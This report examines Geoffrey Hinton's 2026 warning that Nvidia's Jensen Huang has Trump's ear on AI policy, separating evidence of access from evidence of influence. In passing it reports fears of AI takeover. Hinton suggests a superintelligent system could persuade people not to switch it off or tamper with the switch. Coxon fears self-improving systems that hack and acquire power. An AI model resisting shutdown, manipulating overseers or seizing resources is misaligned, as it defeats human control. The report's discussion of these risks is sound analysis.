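# Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Jensen Huang's access to Trump shapes US AI policy

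## Who are Hinton and Huang, and what were they arguing about in September 2026?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the leading seller of the chips used to train and run AI models. On 22 September 2026, the Indian broadcaster NDTV published an interview in which Hinton said that Huang "has Trump's ears" and worried that an industry leader who plays down the dangers of AI could steer the US government away from slowing it. The remark makes one claim about access, that Huang can reach Donald Trump directly by call, meeting or travel, and another about influence, that some US decisions would have gone differently without him. Access is much easier to establish than influence, and evidence of access does not prove influence.

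### Geoffrey Hinton

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, with a number on each connection that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. These numbers, called parameters, start out more or less random. During training, the program compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The language models behind today's chatbots are very large neural networks. For decades, most computer scientists thought the approach was hopeless. "Everybody else said this was a ridiculous thing to study", Hinton recalled in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton Interview* (2024).

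Opinion turned in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in an image-recognition contest and beat every other team by a wide margin. They had trained it on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards. Google bought their small company the next year. Hinton worked at Google until May 2023, when he left to speak freely about the risks of AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses his departure alongside the resignations of 2026. In October 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with the physicist John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible.

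Hinton set out much of his later position in a phone call with the Nobel website that night. Asked what would allay his fears, he said that everybody knows the remedy for climate change and only the political will is missing, but that he had no "simple recipe" for AI. He thought the next few years would decide whether people find a way to deal with the threat of AI systems "getting out of control and taking over". His one concrete request was that governments force the big companies to spend far more of their resources on safety research, and he named OpenAI as a company that should not be free to give that work low priority. This is a milder request than a slowdown, but it rests on the same premise, that the companies will not do enough unless a government compels them. Anyone who believes this has reason to care who advises the president of the United States.

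### Jensen Huang and the chips

Huang founded Nvidia in 1993 with two fellow engineers, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem. The company began in graphics for personal computers and in 1999 released what it called the graphics processing unit, or GPU, according to an older company biography, Siemens' *Jensen Huang, Founder, President and CEO*. Huang was Nvidia's only chief executive until November 2026. Steele (2026) recounts in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals* how Nvidia grew under him from a comfortably successful maker of graphics chips into a $4 trillion company at the centre of the AI boom.

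The processors Nvidia developed for video game graphics also suit AI, because both involve many calculations that can be done at the same time. To draw one frame of a game, a computer must work out the colour of millions of pixels, and it can compute each one without waiting for the others. Nvidia therefore built processors with thousands of small arithmetic units, where an ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful ones at most. Nearly all the computation in training a neural network consists of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another. A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, links tens of thousands of AI chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks or months to train one model. It then needs more chips to answer its users.

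Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, although other firms make them and Google designs its own. It also has partnerships with, and investments in, many of its customers, as Huamani and Madhani (2026) point out in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO just days after rejecting*. Its software strengthens its position because programmers have been writing for its CUDA platform since 2007, and a lab that changes supplier has to rework a good deal of code. A president who wants America to build AI quickly therefore needs Nvidia to supply the chips. Nvidia's products would also be the most convenient thing to control if a president wanted to keep AI from a rival country or slow it down at home, since chips are physical goods that officials can count and stop at a border.

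At the end of October, five weeks after Hinton's remark, *The New York Times* reported that Huang had had an affair with a Chinese businesswoman, whom press reports describe as a suspected spy. Huang admitted the affair and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board ruled out his return on 17 November, then voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him. The board said that its meetings with Huang and input from senior levels of the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026). A committee of independent directors is still investigating, and lawmakers have called for separate inquiries, including into whether Nvidia complied with US export rules (Associated Press, *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026).

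### What "slowing AI" could mean, and what Washington can do

Slowing AI development means delaying the training or release of more capable systems. As a mild measure, a company could hold back a finished model for a few more weeks of testing. Several companies might agree to postpone their next big training runs. A strict law could forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or to release one without a government licence. Delaying release differs from delaying training because a lab barred from selling a new model can still use it in-house, for instance to help build the next one.

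None of this was new in September 2026. In June, Anthropic had called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on AI risk. By early August, signatories of an open letter were asking for controls on the pace of development, *AISN #78* reported.

The US government can act on such requests in several ways, of which export licensing affects Nvidia most directly. Export controls are rules that forbid certain sales abroad or make the seller apply for permission, and the Commerce Department can tighten or loosen them for a given chip and country without a vote in Congress. They slow development in the countries they target, above all China, but not in American labs. Permission to sell also doesn't guarantee a sale. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter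 #62* described how China reversed course in 2025 on buying the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy US export rules, after comments by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies on how to use powers they already have. A president can issue one quickly, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The executive branch can also restrict a single product. Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days the government ordered restrictions on it. Headlines in the archive of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) suggest that the restrictions were gone by 6 July. The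 episode matters for Hinton's worry because it showed that Trump's government could interfere with a frontier model, which left open the question of whether it wanted to by September.

Anything more lasting needs federal law. Congress could set up a licensing system or limit computing power, with penalties for violations, but a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Federal law can also loosen regulation by overriding state laws, which is called pre-emption. California, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress could replace such rules with a stricter national standard, or remove them and put little in their place.

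The president also negotiates agreements with other countries, although a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An agreement is the obvious answer to the usual objection to a slowdown, that whoever slows down alone gets overtaken. It works only if each side can check that the other is keeping its word. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September. The White House can also bargain with companies, and six had signed an accord with it by mid-October.

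The president has a say in each of these policy tools at some stage, in most cases early on. Hinton's remark matters because Huang would not need to win over Congress if he could change the president's mind.

### Coxon's resignation

The September argument began when Jacob Coxon, an engineer little known outside the industry, announced on the social platform X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He posted on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, US time (already the 9th in Europe, the date some accounts give). Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and at Anthropic he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Superintelligence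 means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Coxon particularly feared recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes as a future AI improving its own capabilities automatically. Each improved version would then be better at making the next, and people might lose the ability to follow or stop the process. He expected systems that could hack anything and acquire "real power and resources", and he thought AI could cause human extinction. He also accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His warning was mainly a well-placed insider's forecast about systems that do not exist yet, and outsiders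 have no direct way to test it.

Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). His estimate is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk.

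Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. The charge has some force against a company, but it fits Coxon badly because he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, as he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Giving up those shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show whether he was right.

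Others, including the much better-known Hinton, had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time the public noticed. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a surge of attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew as the heads of the frontier labs called for a slowdown themselves. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay proposing one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX later endorsed it.

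Huang responded on 14 September at a technology conference in Los Angeles, where he also took a call from Trump on stage. He called Coxon courageous and said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. But he said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Hinton's interview with NDTV appeared eight days later. The two men never shared a stage that month, but both addressed whether the danger is serious enough for a government to hold the industry back.

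The main events of September 2026, in order:

- 8 September: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic on X.
- 9 September: News outlets report Hubinger's agreement with Coxon; Coxon tells Axios about the shares he gave up.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay proposing a slowdown.
- 14 September: Huang takes Trump's call on stage at the All-In Summit; US technology stocks slump, and Nvidia's shares fall 3.4 per cent.
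- 17 September: Huang is in Scotland for a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles III.
- 22 September: NDTV publishes its interview with Hinton.
- 29 September: The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that the United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI.

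## What did Hinton tell NDTV?

NDTV published the interview in 2026 under the headline "You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet", after a comparison Hinton had been using for well over a year. The article opens with a two-sentence summary. In the first sentence, Hinton warns of "serious and potentially fatal consequences" unless someone checks AI development in time. In the second, he criticizes Huang, "essentially calling him a profiteer".

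CINA Radio, a Canadian station that plays Bollywood music, reposted only this opening the same day. The repost has no words of Hinton's beyond the headline. It leaves out the phrase about Trump's ears, the interviewer's question and whatever Hinton asked governments to do, so the warning about Huang rests on a three-word quotation and a paraphrase. The missing question matters because Hinton was explaining US policy if he named Huang when asked why Trump won't act, but may only have been describing Huang if asked what he thought of him.

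"Profiteer" also needs care, because it accuses a person of making unfair gains at other people's expense, and the word "essentially" marks it as the broadcaster's summary. Hinton was less certain and more charitable when he discussed technology executives' motives in his own words on CNN's *State of the Union* around the end of 2025. He told the host, Jake Tapper, that he didn't really know what they were thinking. He suspected that they saw a lot of money to be made and would not stop "just for a few lives", according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy*. But he added that they might also believe AI would do a lot of good, and gave the example of driverless cars, which will kill some people but far fewer than ordinary drivers do.

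### The tiger cub

Nolan reported Hinton's comparison for Fortune in April 2025, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Hinton explained it at more length that July in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an episode of the podcast One Decision, whose hosts included Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6. Hinton said humanity is like someone who keeps "a really cute tiger cub as a pet". The owner has reason to fear the grown tiger unless it is certain not to want to kill, because it will certainly be able to.

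Hinton's reasoning starts with how AI is made. Programmers can change what ordinary software does by editing a few lines of code, but a neural network learns from data, so its makers control it roughly as parents control a child, through reward, punishment and example. Hinton expects AI to become more intelligent than people, and doubts that anyone could build such a system without also giving it the ability to wipe people out. He said it might be able to do this just by talking, and gave the example of Trump, whose supporters invaded the Capitol in 2021 although he never went there himself.

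The other host, Kate McCann, asked whether people couldn't just turn the system off at the wall. Hinton called this the obvious sensible question, but said a very persuasive system could talk the people in charge of the switch out of using it, and might also be able to interfere with the switch. If nobody can take the ability away, safety depends on the system not wanting to use it. Hinton said nobody knows how to arrange that and wanted urgent research on it.

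The tiger cub comparison makes the danger look more settled than Hinton thinks it is. Everyone knows what tiger cubs grow into, but he said on the same podcast that with AI "nobody knows what's gonna happen". The comparison does convey why he cares about time. The owner has to learn how to make the animal safe before it is fully grown, and anyone who urges faster growth leaves less time to learn.

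### Five claims in one remark

Hinton's warning about Huang contains five claims, and he did not state all of them.

| Claim | Stated or implied? |
|---|---|
| Huang can reach Trump | Stated: he "has Trump's ears" |
| Huang dismisses the risk | Stated, in paraphrase |
| Huang profits from speed | Implied; "profiteer" is NDTV's word |
| Trump's policy follows Huang's advice | Implied, as something that could happen |
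| As a result, the United States does not slow AI down | Implied, as the outcome Hinton feared |

To have someone's ear usually means having access to them and finding them receptive. Hinton's phrase therefore states access and hints at influence, which may be why it is easy to read as a claim that Huang makes Trump's AI policy. A day later, the American public broadcaster NPR also described Huang as a relentless optimist "with the president's ear". *Understanding Jensen Huang's AI optimism and how it influences President Trump* (Donevan, Ermyas and Summers, 2026) presented a conversation with Huang's biographer, Stephen Witt, about how the relationship "could shape" the future of AI. The title presents influence as a fact, but the description presents it only as a possibility.

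Agreement between NPR and Hinton is weak confirmation, because both were speaking just after Huang's on-stage call with Trump. The Straits Times reported that Trump used the call to dismiss AI dangers as a "hoax" and to attack efforts to slow development as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme. Huang and Trump were therefore publicly on the same side, and Hinton could say so without private knowledge. The call doesn't show whether one had persuaded the other or they already agreed.

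The claim that Huang dismisses the risk is easy to support if the risk is extinction. In September he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. That comment doesn't show whether he dismisses other dangers.

Hinton's fear doesn't depend on Huang's profits, because a sincere optimist with no shares would have the same effect on policy if the president listened to him. The profits do matter to how far Trump should trust Huang's advice. The warning also depends on a premise missing from the table, that the danger is serious enough to justify slowing down. If Huang is right about the risk, he is giving Trump good advice.

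### What Hinton had said about lobbying and money

Hinton had been making a more general version of his remark about Huang since at least 2025. On One Decision he said that big technology companies push politicians in one direction and that the public has to push them in the other, because politicians "will just blow with the wind". He compared this with climate change, where politicians needed voters behind them before they could stand up to the oil companies. By this reasoning, Huang is a strong influence, but politicians would still be pushed in the same direction without him.

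On CNN he applied the idea to the president. He told Tapper that the tech lobby would rather have no regulations and that it "seems to have got to Trump on that". He called Trump's attempt to prevent regulation "crazy". Hinton came close to asserting influence here, but he attributed it to a lobby and qualified it with "seems". He inferred it from the match between what the companies wanted and what Trump was doing, which would fit equally well if Trump had disliked regulation all along.

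Hinton's complaint about profit also predates his quarrel with Huang. In September 2025 he predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers, and blamed the economic system for it. Fortune (2026) recounted that by March 2026 he was accusing the largest technology companies of putting money before safety and of having no serious idea what to do once superintelligence exists. In *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a Substack essay, he says that the law requires companies to try to maximise profits for shareholders but doesn't require them "to not wipe out human beings". This overstates the law, which leaves American directors a good deal of discretion, but he is right that companies are under pressure to put profit first.

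Hinton's thoughts on how money affects speech came from his own experience with Google, which had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked. He declined. "You can't take their money and then not be influenced", he explained on One Decision, because a person ends up censoring himself. In the same interview, he called the popular story of an honest scientist quitting to tell the truth a myth. He said he left because he was 75, could no longer program well and wanted to retire, and that his wish to speak about risk determined only the exact timing.

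Hinton's own exceptions weaken the rule that people on a company's payroll inevitably censor themselves. In the same conversation, he praised Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, as someone who understands the risks and wants to do something about them. In November 2026, he was pleased that Anthropic was warning about the dangers of its own technology, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). People can evidently be paid by AI companies and still warn about the risks. Huang's fortune comes from selling AI chips, but that doesn't mean he must censor himself. His interest in fast development is a reason to check what he says, but it doesn't show whether he is right.

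Hinton himself has some access to Congress. He had recently spoken about AI safeguards in a closed briefing for its members, according to the South Korean outlet NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임”* (2026).

### Why object to advice against slowing if nobody can stop AI?

Hinton has said he sees no chance of stopping AI development. He gave two reasons on One Decision when Dearlove suggested something like a disarmament treaty. AI has too many good uses, in medicine, education and industry, whereas nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up. AI is also much harder to monitor, because no country would give its rivals access to all its servers. This position seems at first to conflict with his complaint that Huang might talk Trump out of slowing AI.

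The complaint makes sense because even a temporary delay can be valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need eight years to learn how to make a superintelligent system benevolent and that the labs will build one in six. No government can prevent the system from arriving, but a two-year delay would give the safety research time to finish. Advice that prevented this delay would then do great harm, even though the adviser and his critic agree that AI is coming either way. If the research needed only four years, the same delay would do nothing except postpone new medicines. The disagreement therefore depends on how long safety will take compared with capability, and nobody knows either figure.

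Hinton also wants measures other than a slowdown. He said on CNN that the least a government could do is make companies test their chatbots properly before release, and he cited chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. He thinks rival countries could work together on preventing an AI takeover, as the Soviet Union and the United States did on preventing nuclear war. In the Substack essay he rejects the companies' description of regulation as a brake: "Progress is like the accelerator, but regulation is the steering wheel." He had been more candid on the podcast, where he admitted that regulation interferes with innovation and that a Wild West would innovate faster. The metaphor is compatible with that admission, since drivers slow down for bends, but a testing requirement that delays a release is still a small slowdown.

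His support for a ban is harder to reconcile with his pessimism. In October 2025 he signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asking for a ban on superintelligence until global safety measures were in place. Less than two weeks later, NDTV reported that he had answered "I don't know" when asked whether he would stop all AI development if he could. NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton*, its index of stories about him, lists both items. His answer is compatible with the letter, which concerned only superintelligence. But a ban on superintelligence, like an international slowdown, would still need the inspections that he had said no country would accept. He has not resolved this conflict, though counting chips instead of inspecting servers may partly avoid it.

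Hinton's next public request was narrower. On 13 October 2026, three weeks after the NDTV interview, he and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body. It would set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and would record containment failures (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Such a body could operate even if no one agreed to halt a training run.

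### The October remarks about Trump

On the day the scientists published their letter, the Guardian ran an interview in which Hinton called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon". Constantin reports that Hinton also said Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" showed he understood "almost nothing" about AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026), Hinton warned against letting companies regulate themselves. He also responded in the interview to Huang, who had meanwhile told him to stop making predictions.

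Most of this adds only tone to the September warning. In 2024 a New York jury did convict Trump of falsifying business records, but that has no bearing on who shapes his AI policy. Hinton has not examined Trump, so "senile" is just an insult. "Corrupt" would be relevant if Hinton had named a decision Trump made in return for a favour from Nvidia, but he names none in the remarks Constantin reports.

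The charge of ignorance is more useful. A president who knows little about a technology may rely heavily on advisers who know a lot, which would make Huang's access matter more. But he might also be swayed by whoever spoke to him last, or fall back on his own instincts about business and China. Ignorance would therefore explain how Huang could influence Trump, but it isn't evidence that Huang did.

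Hinton's hostility to Trump also goes back well before either interview. In June 2026 he told Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, that American science was in a dire state because Trump was doing all he could to undermine it. On One Decision he had suggested that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting programme, was really meant to collect data for manipulating elections, then conceded that this was "just speculation on my part". A week after the Guardian interview he warned of a "fascist drift" in Silicon Valley and said that a Trump victory in the midterm elections would end American democracy, according to Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. His expertise gives weight to what he says about neural networks, but not to his views on Trump's reasons, which he judges as a well-informed opponent reading the same news as everyone else.

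## How close is Huang to Trump?

In a speech at an AI summit in Washington on 23 July 2025, Donald Trump said he had never heard of Nvidia until an adviser told him about it. When he learned how much of the market the company held, he proposed to "break this guy up", according to Nolan (2025), in *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*. He said that was before he "learned the facts of life", and he invited Huang, who was in the audience, to stand up.

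The headline of Nolan's article credits Huang with changing Trump's mind, but Trump said he found out that breaking up such a company was "not easy in that business" before he got to know Huang, "and now I see why". Nolan could not establish when Trump's conversation with the adviser took place, and a joke at a friendly event is poor evidence that Nvidia was ever close to an antitrust case. The speech is better evidence of how quickly the two men got to know each other, since Trump had been back in office for only six months.

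### Dinners, flights and night calls

Huang was at first less close to Trump than his peers were. At Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the heads of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Tesla sat near the president's family, while Huang was travelling in Asia. The two men met at the White House on 31 January and became friendly after a dinner that spring at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home and private club in Florida. Huang described the dinner in an Associated Press interview on 16 June 2026 (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). He recalled that he was in the area to collect an award and Trump told him to drop by. He found the president charismatic and full of questions.

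In the same interview, Huang said that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" and had only ever talked to him about creating jobs, rebuilding American industry, protecting national security and "winning". Huang is the only source for the night calls, and a chief executive gains from seeming close to a president, but Trump has done enough in public to make the calls believable. They are unusual because Trump was seeking out Huang, whereas most executives who want something from a president have to ask for his time.

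Huang's list of the topics Trump brings up with him doesn't include the dangers of AI. That counts a little against Hinton's description of Huang as an adviser who plays them down in private, but the list doesn't cover what Huang says in reply. It was also three months old by September, when Trump called him about those dangers.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, described Mar-a-Lago differently, complaining that Huang had time for "a $1 million-a-head dinner" there but would not testify before a Senate committee. She and Huang may have been talking about the same evening, but neither account establishes that he paid. Attending the spring dinner did not protect Nvidia for long. Within two weeks, the company disclosed that the government had restricted sales of its H20 chip to China.

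Nvidia donated $1 million to the committee that organised Trump's inauguration, and later contributed to the ballroom he is building at the White House. Amazon and Meta gave the same amount for the inauguration, and several of the largest technology companies are also paying for the ballroom. The gifts may have kept Nvidia in good standing, but they can't explain why Trump came to like Huang in particular.

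Trump also gave Huang a platform at a White House event on investment in America on 30 April 2025. A photograph of the two shaking hands there illustrates *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026). In May 2025 Huang was among the executives who joined Trump in Saudi Arabia, and in September he attended the state banquet at Windsor Castle during Trump's visit to Britain. Boak reports that Trump insists on bringing Huang on foreign trips. Air Force One stopped in Alaska to pick him up on the way to a state visit to China in 2026.

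Presidents take business leaders abroad partly for show, because the trip can end with signed contracts. AI chips are among the American goods that foreign governments most want to buy, so Huang would be a useful guest even for a president who disliked him. But a long flight, unlike a banquet, gives him hours near the president with few rivals present.

Trump has publicly credited Huang with helping to change one of his decisions, though it had nothing to do with AI. In October 2025, he called off an imminent deployment of federal agents to San Francisco. He wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that friends in the area had phoned to ask him not to go ahead, and he named Huang and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. This comes close to influence in the strict sense, but it isn't conclusive, because Trump had also spoken to the city's mayor, and naming two prominent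 friends was a graceful way to back down.

Huang also acknowledged limits to his reach. In June 2026, when Trump was musing in public about the government owning shares in AI companies, Huang told the Associated Press that he wasn't sure what officials wanted to achieve and that he hadn't "had a dialogue with them about that". If this is true, Trump, who calls Huang at night, was considering a large change for the AI industry without consulting him.

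### The call at the All-In Summit

The best-documented conversation between Huang and Trump took place in front of an audience on 14 September 2026, while Huang was on a panel at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The hosts of the All-In podcast run the conference. One of them, David Sacks, was an AI adviser to Trump and had been among Huang's allies in the White House during Huang's lobbying in 2025. Amodei had published his essay proposing a slowdown two days before the panel, and technology shares were falling.

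Trump phoned Huang while Huang was on stage, according to Kobie (2026) in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*. Huang put the call on speaker and told the president that he was "speaking with the world". Trump said that neither robots nor AI would take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He then praised data centres, saying that they made people and states wealthy and were "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

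He also said that resistance to AI was playing into the hands of people who did not want it to happen. These "could be political people. It could also be China", The Straits Times quoted him as saying. He criticised states that refuse permits for new data centres. Huang agreed with him and said that Trump had seen through the complexities.

Huang's praise for Coxon at the same event doesn't fit well with what the president had said. Huang said companies should take whistleblowers like Coxon seriously, but they would have no reason to if the danger were a hoax. He had also told the Associated Press in June that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards. Huang could have told Trump on stage that some of the concerns were real, but he complimented the president instead.

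The call therefore supports Hinton's claim that Huang has access to Trump, but it does not establish whether Huang influences him. Trump had Huang's number and called him during a working day, and Huang felt free to put him on speaker. But Trump went further than Huang did, and he already used the same arguments about wealth, political opponents and China to promote data centres, so he did not sound as if he was repeating what Huang had told him. Huang approved, in front of investors and reporters, of a view the president already held. Such approval may still make a president less likely to reconsider, but nobody can measure that effect from the public conversation alone.

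Neither Kobie nor The Straits Times reports whether Trump and Huang arranged the call beforehand. It may have been a joint public statement against the slowdown, or Trump may have happened to call a friend who was on stage discussing the subject he wanted to talk about.

On 8 October, Trump presented Huang with the National Medal of Science in Washington, as shown in a photograph accompanying Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*.

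### The resignation

The strongest evidence of what Trump would do for Huang came in November, after press reports linked Huang to a businesswoman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 12 November Nvidia announced Huang's resignation without giving a reason. The board had accepted it a day earlier, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Trump later said the board had "probably" forced him out.

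The directors made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and began to look for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. They also appointed Harvey Jones as Nvidia's first chair. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that Jones told investors on 17 November that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back.

Trump was already softening toward Huang. On 16 November he told reporters he didn't know whether the woman was a spy. Asked whether Huang should return, he said he "would not mind that" and that Huang had learned a big lesson. By Friday 20 November he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back". Mollman reports that Trump also told the White House briefing he had discussed Huang with China's president, Xi Jinping, who had called Huang a brilliant man. Over the same week Nvidia's shares fell steeply,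 pulling the market down, and by Friday the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year.

### The weekend of 21 and 22 November

Accounts of what happened next come largely from unnamed officials and differ on who did the most. *The New York Times* reported that Trump decided late that week to do whatever he could to get Huang his job back, even though his own national security agencies believed the woman was a Chinese intelligence asset who might also have been involved in smuggling Nvidia chips. He asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board, according to the extracts in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026).

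Politico reported that Vance played a central part in persuading the directors, after concluding there was too little evidence of wrongdoing by Huang. The News International's *JD Vance played key role in Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's reinstatement* (2026) attributes this account to White House allies, who may have reason to overstate his role. In either account, the pressure came from the top of the government.

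*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump posted on Sunday that both Nvidia and the country would be better off with Huang back. Trump also dialled into an Nvidia board meeting to argue for Huang's return. The news site Semafor first reported the call, citing a single unnamed source, but Trump soon removed most of the doubt by boasting that he had "convinced" the directors, according to *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026). His communications director, Steven Cheung, said that the president had been "totally involved".

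Nvidia announced the reinstatement on Monday 23 November, describing the vote as unanimous but not saying when it took place. Many news reports date the decision to Monday, but Tangermann puts the vote on Sunday evening. The earlier time fits better with Trump's remark to CNBC, repeated in Political Wire's *Trump Spoke to Nvidia Board About Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had spoken to Huang on Sunday night before the board announced its decision. Nvidia's shares rose by about 30 per cent when trading opened.

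### What the board got from the government

The directors cited "input from senior levels of the United States government" for their confidence that Huang posed no security risk, but they named no official and described no evidence. Trump was more direct on CNBC that day. He told Eamon Javers, "They did ask for assurance on the national security threat ...". He added that this held "at least with everything we know", according to the transcript that ChinaTechNews reposted as *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

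A company's directors have a legal duty to act with care on behalf of its shareholders. If they rehired a chief executive whom the security services suspected of being compromised, and the suspicion proved right, shareholders could sue them for ignoring the warning. A statement from the government that it sees no such risk gives the directors a defence that no ordinary friend of Huang's could provide, because they can show that they asked the people best placed to know. *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a specialist in corporate governance who said Huang's return became "inevitable" once the board was no longer legally vulnerable.

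The assurance is weaker as evidence that Huang is no security risk, because it came from a president who had already called for the outcome and whose agencies reportedly had doubts. Javers asked about a report that the woman had been in touch with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security during the affair. Trump replied, "Well, who isn't in contact?", and pointed out that he himself had just met Xi. He thought losing Huang's "brain power" would be a far bigger threat. He said officials had done "a pretty good investigation" of possible export law violations and felt that Huang himself was exonerated, though Trump wasn't sure that was the right word.

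Trump's words did not close the investigations. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*, lists those still open on 23 November:

- California's attorney general has subpoenaed Nvidia. The office is examining whether Nvidia or its chief executive helped China get hold of powerful chips or company secrets, and whether either of them deceived investors about that danger.
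- The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, is looking into Nvidia's disclosures to investors, according to press reports.
- The FBI is investigating Huang's relationship with the businesswoman and any ties to Chinese intelligence, according to Trump.
- The Justice Department is examining whether entities linked to her helped smuggle products of Super Micro, a large Nvidia customer, into China, according to Bloomberg.
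- Three House committees expect Huang and Nvidia's general counsel to appear before them, and Huang has agreed to testify publicly in the Senate.
- Nvidia's independent directors are continuing their own inquiry.

The Chinese government rejects the allegations about its intelligence services. Megaspeed, the businesswoman's former employer, says that its business is lawful and that she left in August 2025. Trump called Huang a "National Treasure" and, in the same statement, asked Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance. Some lawmakers called the reinstatement "reckless", while well-known technology figures applauded it, according to CBS News' *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*.

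### Friendship or the stock market?

Trump went well beyond taking Huang's calls when he intervened in Nvidia's choice of chief executive on Huang's behalf, against reported advice from his own agencies. Few presidents have intervened so personally in such a decision at a private company. But he had at least one motive that would have applied even if he hadn't known Huang, because Nvidia is so large that its fall was reducing the savings of millions of Americans. When Javers asked whether the sell-off had affected his thinking, Trump said "Probably so", then added that the long term mattered more, because Huang had "other chips in his brain". Officials also attributed his push to economic concerns, according to a video report accompanying CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*.

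Trump also seems to have acted on his own initiative. According to the *Times*, he made up his mind before sending Vance to talk to Huang. The episode is evidence that Trump is willing to act on Huang's behalf, but not that he follows Huang's advice.

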